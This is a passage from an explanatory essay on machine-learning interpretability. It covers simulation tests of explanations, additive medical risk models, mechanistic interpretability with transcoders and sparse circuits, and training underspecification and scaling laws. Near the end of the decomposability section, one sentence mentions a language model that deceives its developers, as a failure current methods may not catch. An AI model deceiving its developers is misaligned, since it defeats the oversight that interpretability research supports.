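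Explanations were less useful for prediction outside yes-or-no questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of the five language models that were asked to predict their behaviour. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often false. Mayne and colleagues' positive result may therefore depend on the kind of question they used.

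### Language models in place of human participants

Using software instead of people makes these tests cheap enough to run on thousands of cases. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an earlier attempt, in which researchers trained algorithms to do the participants' task and checked the results against human studies. Language models need no such training, but they are not always good substitutes for people. On the questions Hong and Roth gave to both, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

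In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, Poché and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that language models could predict many of a text classifier's outputs without seeing any explanations or examples of its behaviour. One such classifier inferred a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. On several datasets, the language models still predicted more than 70% of the outputs from just the text, a description of the task and the names of the possible answers.

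The classifier was right in half the cases, so someone who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a language model has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Balancing the cases this way therefore prevents a participant from scoring well by knowing the right answers, but not by making the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually changed few of the predictions. For one group of biographies, one method explained the "dentist" label with words that counted against it, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another gave words that counted for it, such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The average score was 71% with either method.

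One remedy is to hide the names of the answers, so that the language model has to choose between "Class 1" and "Class 2". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They tested an explanation that only named the class, such as "surgeon" for "Class 1". It said nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons, but it beat every real explanation method because it revealed what the label meant. The researchers recommended including such an explanation as a check, testing on more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the language model cannot easily solve alone. The language models they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning. A larger model might make better use of explanations, but it might also need them less.

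Hong and Roth, like Mayne and colleagues, avoided part of this problem by measuring how much explanations improved predictions compared with having no explanation. But an explanation can also improve predictions by helping the reader solve the task, even if it contains no information specific to the model. One way to check for this is to replace the explanation with one from a different model.

Mayne and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with those from other models that had given the same original answer. The model's own explanations were slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, and the differences for the other families were smaller. Mayne and colleagues took this as evidence that models have some special access to their own workings. The results do suggest this, but roughly nine-tenths of the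 benefit did not depend on which model had written the explanation.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth found a larger difference between a model's own reasoning and another model's. They asked three small models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had GPT-5 mini predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning that a model wrote before it answered raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while reasons given after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

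The study also tested attributions, which identify the parts of a passage that most affect an answer. Showing the most influential sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, while showing single words added almost nothing. When a language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Written reasoning was the most useful kind of explanation in this test, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.

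### Correct predictions from an unfaithful explanation

Mayne and colleagues started from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. But an explanation that helps an observer predict isn't necessarily faithful. Suppose a neural network rates pneumonia patients as high-risk whenever their records contain the code for the geriatric ward, but its explanation cites their age. Almost everyone on that ward is over 75, so a nurse who believes the explanation will predict the network's outputs correctly nearly every time. She will start making mistakes when the hospital moves younger patients onto the ward.

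A simulation test might not reveal this. Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from real records to keep them realistic, but in real records age and ward usually go together. Researchers who write the changes themselves can separate the two, but they risk producing cases that would never occur, such as an altered film review in Hase and Bansal's study that contained the phrase "vibrant with devoid events".

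Even the original principle holds only if the observer can use the explanation. A complete printout of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful but would not help the nurse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own test.

A simulation score that is good compared with a fair baseline is evidence that the person tested can predict the model's outputs on similar cases. That may be enough for the nurse if she only wants to know which patients the system will flag. A hospital that wants to know whether the network relies on age or on the ward also needs someone to change one without changing the other, or to examine what the parts of the network do.

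## Decomposability: whether each part of a model has a meaning

Examining a model's parts helps only if someone can tell what they stand for. Lipton called a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". In a decision tree, for example, one branch might correspond to all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton linked decomposability to "intelligibility", the word Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke used in 2012 for models in which a person can inspect what each input contributes.

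Decomposability requires the inputs to have meanings too, so some very small models lack it. Suppose a hospital's software compresses forty blood tests into three numbers and feeds them to a linear model. The model has only four parameters, but a doctor who reads that "component 2" has a weight of 0.5 can't relate that weight to anything measured in the patient's blood.

### Reading the pneumonia formula part by part

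In the invented pneumonia formula, low blood pressure has a weight of 1.2, so it adds 1.2 to the log-odds of dying and multiplies the odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The weight therefore means that if two patients are the same age and both or neither are confused, the one with low blood pressure has about 3.3 times the odds of dying. Confusion multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Each year of age multiplies them by 1.03, and ten years by 1.35.

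These factors multiply the odds, but people easily mistake them for multipliers of the risk. Low blood pressure raises the confused 70-year-old's odds from 0.33 to 1.11, but only doubles his risk, from 25% to 52%. For a 40-year-old who is not confused, the same weight raises the risk from about 6% to 17%.

The constant, −4, is harder to interpret. It gives the log-odds for a patient aged zero with normal blood pressure and no confusion, and a hospital that treats only adults has no such patient. The developers could write the formula with (age − 70) in place of age and change the constant to −1.9. Every prediction would stay the same, but the constant would give the log-odds for a 70-year-old with normal blood pressure and no confusion, whose risk is 13%. Whether a parameter has an intuitive meaning can thus depend on how the developers write the formula.

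The calculations also have meanings. Adding up the three contributions means assuming that low blood pressure multiplies the odds by 3.3 for everyone, whether they are 20 or 90. A doctor can question this assumption without any data, because she can see it in the formula.

### One curve for each input

A straight line is often a poor description of how an input affects risk. The formula treats the step from 20 to 21 exactly like the step from 80 to 81. A generalized additive model drops this restriction by replacing each weight with a curve:

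log-odds = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(heart rate) + …

To find what age contributes for a particular patient, a doctor locates the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the first curve and reads off the curve's height at that point. She does the same for the other inputs and adds up the results. The pneumonia formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built such a model with 46 inputs from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The age curve is flat at about −0.25 up to age 50, then climbs to about 0.35 at 85, a difference of 0.6 that multiplies the odds of death by 1.8. The temperature curve is low between 36°C and 40°C, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7. The researchers shifted each curve so that its average over the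 training patients was zero, so deleting a curve doesn't raise or lower the predictions on average.

Some inputs matter in combination, so the researchers also added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs and displayed these as heat maps. The model then had 56 terms in all and was at least as accurate on these patients as the less readable models they tried.

The curves also showed that the input called "heart rate" actually recorded only abnormal heart rates. Its value was 0 for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none. Apparently the people who compiled the data had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Caruana and colleagues noticed this only because the curve had a strange shape.

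### Why asthma lowered the predicted risk

The asthma problem goes back to a mid-1990s research project that compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another system produced if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma.

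The rule correctly described the records, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) later mentioned a second reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The rule was dangerous because the model was meant to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. According to Caruana and colleagues, people with asthma are at much higher risk than average if they are not admitted.

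The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural networks, such as removing the asthma input and training again. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because they had found the problem by reading the rules and could not read the networks to look for others like it. A network might also have linked pregnancy with low risk if doctors treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had picked up the same asthma pattern, but in a single weight that someone could change by hand.

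Their caution looks justified in hindsight. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built two decades later again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana noted that the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, and that the 1990s neural network had probably learned those patterns without anyone knowing.

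An expert can repair the additive model by flattening the asthma term or redrawing it above zero, but choosing the new value is harder than finding the fault. The records show how people with asthma fared with the care they received, and withholding that care to see what happens would be unethical, so doctors would have to choose the value using their own judgement. Deleting the asthma input and retraining the model might not work either, because related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

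### A weight that changes sign

A part can have an obvious meaning and still mislead readers. Lipton warned that the weights of a linear model depend on which other inputs it contains, and gave flu vaccination as an example. The invented figures below show how this happens.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Share with flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
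| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All vaccinated | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% |
| All unvaccinated | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

Vaccination halves the share of people with flu in both age groups, but flu is more common among vaccinated people overall because most of them are old, and old people catch it far more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

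Suppose a developer trains a logistic regression to predict flu with vaccination as its only input. The odds of flu are 82/918 for vaccinated people and 56/944 for unvaccinated people, a ratio of 1.5, so vaccination gets a weight of about +0.41. If the developer adds an input for being old and retrains on the same people with the same procedure, the weight on vaccination becomes about −0.80, which multiplies the odds by 0.45. Both weights are easy to read.

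Neither weight is a mistake. If all we know about someone is that she has had the vaccine, she is probably old, so we should predict a higher risk of flu. But it would be wrong to read +0.41 as the effect of the vaccine, and a health service that did so might stop vaccinating the people who benefit most.

Additive models have the same problem. Caruana and colleagues cautioned that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change some of the remaining curves, and that even an intelligible model describes only correlations. They could not tell, for instance, whether a small jump in risk at 67 came from retirement and changes in health insurance, from some other variable, or from chance. The asthma problem is harder to fix than the vaccination problem. Adding age as an input corrects the sign for vaccination, but the pneumonia model is missing the treatment, which the hospital has not yet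 chosen when it asks for a prediction.

### Looking for meaningful parts in a neural network

The weights of a neural network have no labels, but researchers have long hoped to find meaningful parts inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this effort back to the 1980s. It describes how Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. The field is now called mechanistic interpretability.

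A single unit in a language model, the natural place to look for a meaning, often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely reason. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

An invented network with two units and three symptoms shows how this could work. The network represents fever as the pair of values (1, 0), cough as (−0.5, 0.87) and rash as (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 in the first unit could mean a cough or a rash, so that unit has no clear meaning alone, but the two values together identify the symptom. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once, because the values for a patient with all three symptoms cancel to (0, 0), the same as for a patient with none.

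Researchers call the directions that stand for concepts features, and they search for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network, and they use it as follows:

1. They run the original network on a large amount of text and record the values of its units at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to convert each set of values into a much longer list of features, and then to rebuild the original values from that list.
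3. During training they penalise both errors in the rebuilt values and the number or strength of active features, so that most features are zero for any one word.
4. They collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".
5. They change the feature inside the original network and check whether the output changes as the label suggests.

Given the values (−0.5, 0.87), a good autoencoder for the invented network would output fever 0, cough 1 and rash 0. A circuit is a group of features or units, together with the connections through which they carry out a task.

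### Tracing an answer through a language model

Ameisen and colleagues used a related tool, the transcoder, which imitates what a layer computes as well as the values it contains. They replaced layers of a language model with transcoders and traced how features affected one another as the model produced an answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, they used up to 30 million features. On average, about 235 of these were active for each word or word fragment.

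*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion report by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), gives an example. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

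Such clear results are the exception. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those insights captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the version with transcoders chose the same next word as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones. Ameisen and colleagues added "error nodes" to stand for whatever the features fail to explain. When Claude refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled spelling, almost everything the researchers could find on the scrambled words was error nodes, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal.

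The method also leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the researchers could trace the answer "B" back to the option with that letter, but they could not see the more important step of how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

The labels given to features are another weakness. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew, so the parts that researchers find depend partly on the transcoder's size. In arithmetic, where they could check a feature against every possible sum, they discovered that they had mislabelled several. For example, they thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for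 adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Researchers can't check features this completely for most concepts, such as harmful requests.

### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to take apart. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

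One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detected any quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network used the detector to locate the opening mark, copied its type and output the matching mark.

Another circuit determined whether the model closed one square bracket or two. It averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicated a list within a list. Knowing what the circuit did, Gao and colleagues predicted an error they had not yet observed, in which a long list would dilute the average and the model would close one bracket where it needed two. The full model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

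These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and a researcher spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely. Gao and colleagues concluded that fully interpreting the most advanced models with this method is not feasible.

The pruning used to find these small circuits may also partly create them. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori confirmed that sparse models usually yield smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task. The model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The original model presumably had no mechanism for the nonsense task, so the pruning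 procedure had in effect built one by choosing which parts to delete.

Drori also found units whose meaning changed, including one that was active for women's names in the pruned circuit but for men's names in the full model. Drori blamed the pruning method and left open whether sparse training itself is promising. This objection applies less to the bracket circuit, because the mistake predicted from it also appeared in the full model.

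Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning and came closer to meeting Lipton's demand that every parameter have a meaning. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

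In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that worked reliably on fresh text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no rule that worked. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim pointed out that their rules could refer only to nearby words, so some weights may have meanings that the rules could not express. They also stressed that a rule shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

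### Several decompositions that fit equally well

More than one decomposition of a model may pass every test. For example, a model can compute "exactly one of these two statements is true" as "at least one is true, and they are not both true", or as "the first is true and the second false, or the reverse". The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on this function and others like it, keeping the networks small enough to list every possible explanation of certain kinds. They found that many different circuits within a single network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the kind of test that supports the Texas example, in which researchers change an intermediate value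 and check that the output changes accordingly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also contain structurally different circuits that do the same job.

Researchers disagree about which units to use when describing a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which weakens the case for replacing neurons with those features. Transcoders can misrepresent a chain of several steps as a set of single steps with the same result, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. That finding comes from a toy model whose true steps the researchers knew, but Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed something similar in their own work, where a chain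 of features for Copenhagen collapsed into one layer.

Méloux and colleagues suggested that rival explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control a network. That seems right for many purposes. A hospital can find out whether its network uses the ward code by changing the code and watching the output, without knowing the steps in between. But suppose that in one decomposition the network estimates a patient's frailty before the risk, and in another, equally good decomposition it doesn't. The hospital then cannot truthfully tell the patient's daughter that the network estimated her father to be frail.

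### From the parts to the whole

A person who understands each curve in a purely additive model needs only addition to understand the whole, because the developers have ruled out combinations of inputs. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible groups of three, and a neural network can use any of them. Even the ten pairs in the pneumonia model make a difference. Risk generally rises with age, but Caruana and colleagues found that among cancer patients the youngest had the highest risk, so someone who studied only the age curve would misjudge the risk for those patients.

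The number of terms in a model can also make it hard to understand. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, and the researchers showed only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For one patient, these were all drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects, which together multiplied the odds of readmission by about 4.7. A doctor could learn a good deal from that list about the patient, who is clearly having aggressive chemotherapy, but would still not know whether the other 4,450 terms contained something like the asthma problem.

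Nobody has yet broken a large neural network down into a full set of meaningful parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that advanced models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was still unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers.

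Understanding the whole calculation would also not tell a hospital everything it needs to know. Intensive care is not among the pneumonia model's 46 inputs, so a person could understand all 56 terms without learning why asthma lowered the predicted risk. The explanation came from people who knew how hospitals had treated patients with asthma.

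## Algorithmic transparency: whether the training procedure is understood

Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton used the term, means understanding the training procedure. A hospital needs someone with that understanding to predict what it will get if it trains a model again on next year's records, because understanding the model's parts isn't enough. Other writers use the same term for two quite different things.

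### Three meanings of the phrase

Lipton applied the term "algorithmic transparency" to "the learning algorithm itself", asking whether it converges and whether it produces a unique solution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* instead defines it as understanding "the process followed by the model to produce any given output", and Belle and Papantonis adopted that meaning. The XAI survey supports its definition with Lipton's point that people understand the error surface of a linear model. But the error surface describes training, and someone could understand it fully without seeing the finished model.

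In public policy, algorithmic transparency means that organisations should tell people that they use an algorithm and which factors influence its decisions. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska used the phrase this way in 2016 when writing about algorithms in digital news, but the idea goes back to the automated credit scores of the 1970s.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a company trains the pneumonia formula by logistic regression and sells access to it but keeps the formula secret. Statisticians understand the training method thoroughly, but the public knows nothing about the system and the hospital's doctors can't follow its calculations. Anyone with a calculator can follow the 25-parameter neural network that Slack and colleagues printed on a worksheet, though nobody can prove in general where training such a network will end. A hospital could satisfy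 a disclosure policy by publishing the purpose, data and test results of a large network that reads X-rays, even if nobody could follow the network's calculations or guarantee the result of its training.

Lipton's meaning is the one that needs its own name, because "disclosure" is a clearer word for the policy meaning and "simulatability" already largely covers following a model from input to output.

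### Why logistic regression reaches the same answer from any start

To train the pneumonia formula, a developer needs a measure of how wrong it is. Logistic regression uses the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual outcome. The formula gives the confused 70-year-old a 25% risk of death. If he survives, the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29, and if he dies, it is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Training searches for the four parameters with the lowest total loss over all patients.

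One can picture the total loss as a landscape in which each position is a choice of parameters and the height is the loss. Training starts at one position and repeatedly steps downhill. In some landscapes, it could stop in a shallow valley even though there is a deeper one elsewhere.

Logistic regression can't get stuck in a valley when there is a lower point elsewhere, because the log loss of a linear model is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the loss surface never passes below the surface. Suppose training stopped at point A although another point, B, was lower. The line from A to B slopes downwards, and the surface between them is never above the line. A small step from A towards B would therefore have lowered the loss, so A was not the bottom of a valley. If the valley floor isn't flat, there is only one lowest point.

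Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients and uses low blood pressure as the only input. Of the 100 patients with normal blood pressure, 10 died, and of the 100 with low blood pressure, 25 died. The loss is lowest with a constant of −2.20 and a weight of 1.10, which reproduce both death rates. Training will reach these values whether the two numbers start at 0 and 0 or at 5 and −5, as long as the steps aren't too large and training runs long enough. Lipton pointed out that people can prove in advance that training will reach the same answer from different starting points, even for data they haven't seen. That gives some confidence in a system that retrains automatically on new records.

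Training has more than one possible answer if one input repeats another. Suppose each patient's record notes twice whether their blood pressure was low, once in the ambulance and once on the ward, and the two entries always agree. Only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, so every pair of weights with the best sum fits the data equally well. If both weights start at 0, training ends with 0.55 and 0.55. If the ambulance weight starts at 2 and the ward weight at 0, it ends with 1.55 and −0.45, because each step changes both weights by the same amount.

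Both models give a patient with low blood pressure a 25% risk. But if ambulance crews stop recording blood pressure and the computer enters 0, one model gives the patient 16% and the other 7%.

The loss has no lowest point if the inputs separate the two outcomes perfectly. If every confused patient in the records died and every other patient survived, the developer could always reduce the loss by making the weight on confusion larger and the constant more negative. Both numbers would grow in magnitude until someone stopped the training. Even then, researchers can predict where training is heading. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) cites a proof that the relative sizes of the weights approach those that separate the two groups by the widest gap. Developers commonly add a small penalty for large weights, which gives the loss a single lowest point.

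Support vector machines, which separate two groups by the widest possible gap, also have a convex loss. They therefore do well on Lipton's test, although Belle and Papantonis listed algorithmic transparency as "not applicable" to them.

The proof that training finds a unique answer guarantees only that the weights will be the best for the given data and measure of loss, so the model can still be bad. If a hospital retrained a logistic regression every winter on records like those Caruana and colleagues studied, it would probably get the same dangerous result for asthma each time.

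### Why neural networks have no such guarantee

Even without looking at any data, one can see that a neural network's loss isn't convex. Suppose a trained network has two hidden units, one that responds to fever and one that responds to old age. If a developer swaps the two units along with all their connections, the outputs and the loss stay the same. But halfway between these two settings, both units respond to the same mixture of fever and age, and the network usually predicts worse. A convex loss can't be higher halfway between two settings that have equal loss. A layer of 100 units can be rearranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ such ways.

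These rearranged copies are harmless because they all behave alike. But a network can also have many good solutions that behave differently, and chance affects which one training finds. Developers start from random weights, because units that started out identical would receive identical adjustments and never learn different things. They usually also shuffle the training cases. A number called the random seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the cases.

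In 2016, Lipton wrote that nobody understood how the training methods for neural networks worked, or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Ten years later, Simon and colleagues still called the field's understanding "primitive". They pointed out, however, that developers can see everything about training, since they choose the network's design, data, objective and rule for updating the weights, and can record every weight at every step. Training is hard to understand because all of these interact in complicated ways.

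### Models with equal test scores that behave differently

The lack of a unique answer matters because some models with good test scores behave badly in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that this happens often. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data.

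In one experiment, researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, the average accuracy was 75.9%, and individual models typically differed from it by only 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the typical difference rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. A developer would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another based on the ordinary scores. A good result on one kind of damaged picture, such as pixelated ones, also did not reliably indicate a good result on another.

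*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), written by two of the researchers, describes the medical tests in plainer terms. The team trained models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, then tried them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The seed affected accuracy on these photographs more than the ordinary tests suggested. Models that recognised skin conditions had stable accuracy overall, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied with the seed. In models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, the seed affected how much they relied on the hospital's operations instead of the patient's physiology. This is much like the difference between a pneumonia network that uses the ward code and one that uses age.

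Convexity does not prevent all of these problems. The researchers also examined polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants, usually by adding up a weighted contribution from each. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many of the inputs are nearly redundant, like the two blood pressure entries, and so scores that work equally well in one population may perform differently in another.

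D'Amour and Heller recommended that developers write down what they require of a model beyond accuracy on held-out cases, and design stress tests for each application. A hospital that plans to buy new cameras, for instance, could first test the model on photographs taken with them.

Later researchers looked for the same effect in language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) completed a set of fifty training runs, with ten seeds for each of five small models, and found several outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagreed about the next word. The models grew more alike early in training and then diverged. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones did not. Agreement was also weaker for rare words than for common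 ones. Larger size therefore seems to reduce the seed's influence on average, though perhaps least for words a hospital would care about, such as the names of rare diseases.

### What theory can predict before training

Some results of training a neural network are now quite predictable. The best-known example is the loss of a language model in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. This is the log loss again, applied to the text that actually came next. As models grow, the average loss closely follows a formula called a scaling law:

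loss = E + A ÷ pᵃ + B ÷ dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large one. If a were 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the second term, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

Extrapolating from small models to larger ones requires careful tuning of the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on larger ones. They varied the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each step. They could not see a law when they tried 4 combinations of settings for each model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They warned that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate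 to much larger models.

Researchers usually measure the exponents a and b without being able to explain their values. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents the first theory that predicts one of them for real text. The theory uses two properties of a language: how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. Its predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text. It covers only the case in which the amount of data limits performance, and Simon and colleagues considered the general problem still open.

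Simon and colleagues gathered many other regularities, including some in how training proceeds. One involves the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. In a simple bowl-shaped valley with curvature k, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηk. The steps therefore overshoot by more and more if k is greater than 2 ÷ η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. When researchers train a typical network on all its data at once, the greatest curvature rises to about 2 ÷ η and then stays close to it while training continues. Theorists can now explain why the curvature stops rising there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

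Theory also gives rules for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider, so developers can find a good value on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wide one.

Simon and colleagues concluded that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they compared to mechanics in physics. The successes they cite support this, and many of their predictions are easy to test. But they aim to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to provide guarantees for the worst case. Even if they succeed, a maintainer may not get a proof like the one for linear models, though she might still be able to predict how most training runs will go.

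### Abilities that are harder to predict

A hospital that buys a language model will care less about its average loss than about whether it can summarise a patient's notes correctly, for example. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, it fluctuated, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. One test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one study and a smooth one in another that used more answer choices.

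These results came from studies of fairly small models, and better methods may make more tasks predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law when researchers control the conditions. Accuracy is much less regular across models that different developers trained in different ways.

Chance may explain some of the sudden jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, models of the same size fall into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group depending on their random seed. Suppose three of ten models answer 95% of questions correctly and the other seven only 25%. The average is 46%, although no model scores close to that. As models get larger, the chance of landing in the high-scoring group can rise gradually, while a developer who trains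 only one model of each size sees a sudden jump.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links these leaps to the point in training when a model learns which earlier words to draw on for a task. Its experiments used models of the same five sizes as van der Wal and colleagues' set, again with ten seeds each. An ability appeared abruptly at that point, and the timing varied at random. The largest model size was 410 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, so it is unclear how much the leading models' abilities depend on chance.

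Pretraining loss contains some information about a model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues' *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they learned from the same data. A developer could therefore compare losses to check that a cheaper model trained on the same data is as good as an existing one. But she would still have to test one of them to find out what they can do.

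Even this connection applies only to pretraining. Developers then train language models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers, for example to scientific or programming problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies use the loss to set limits on AI development.

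According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability. Theory explains even less about traits such as a model's personality and goals, which Simon and colleagues compared to the subject matter of psychology and placed furthest from their own mechanics.

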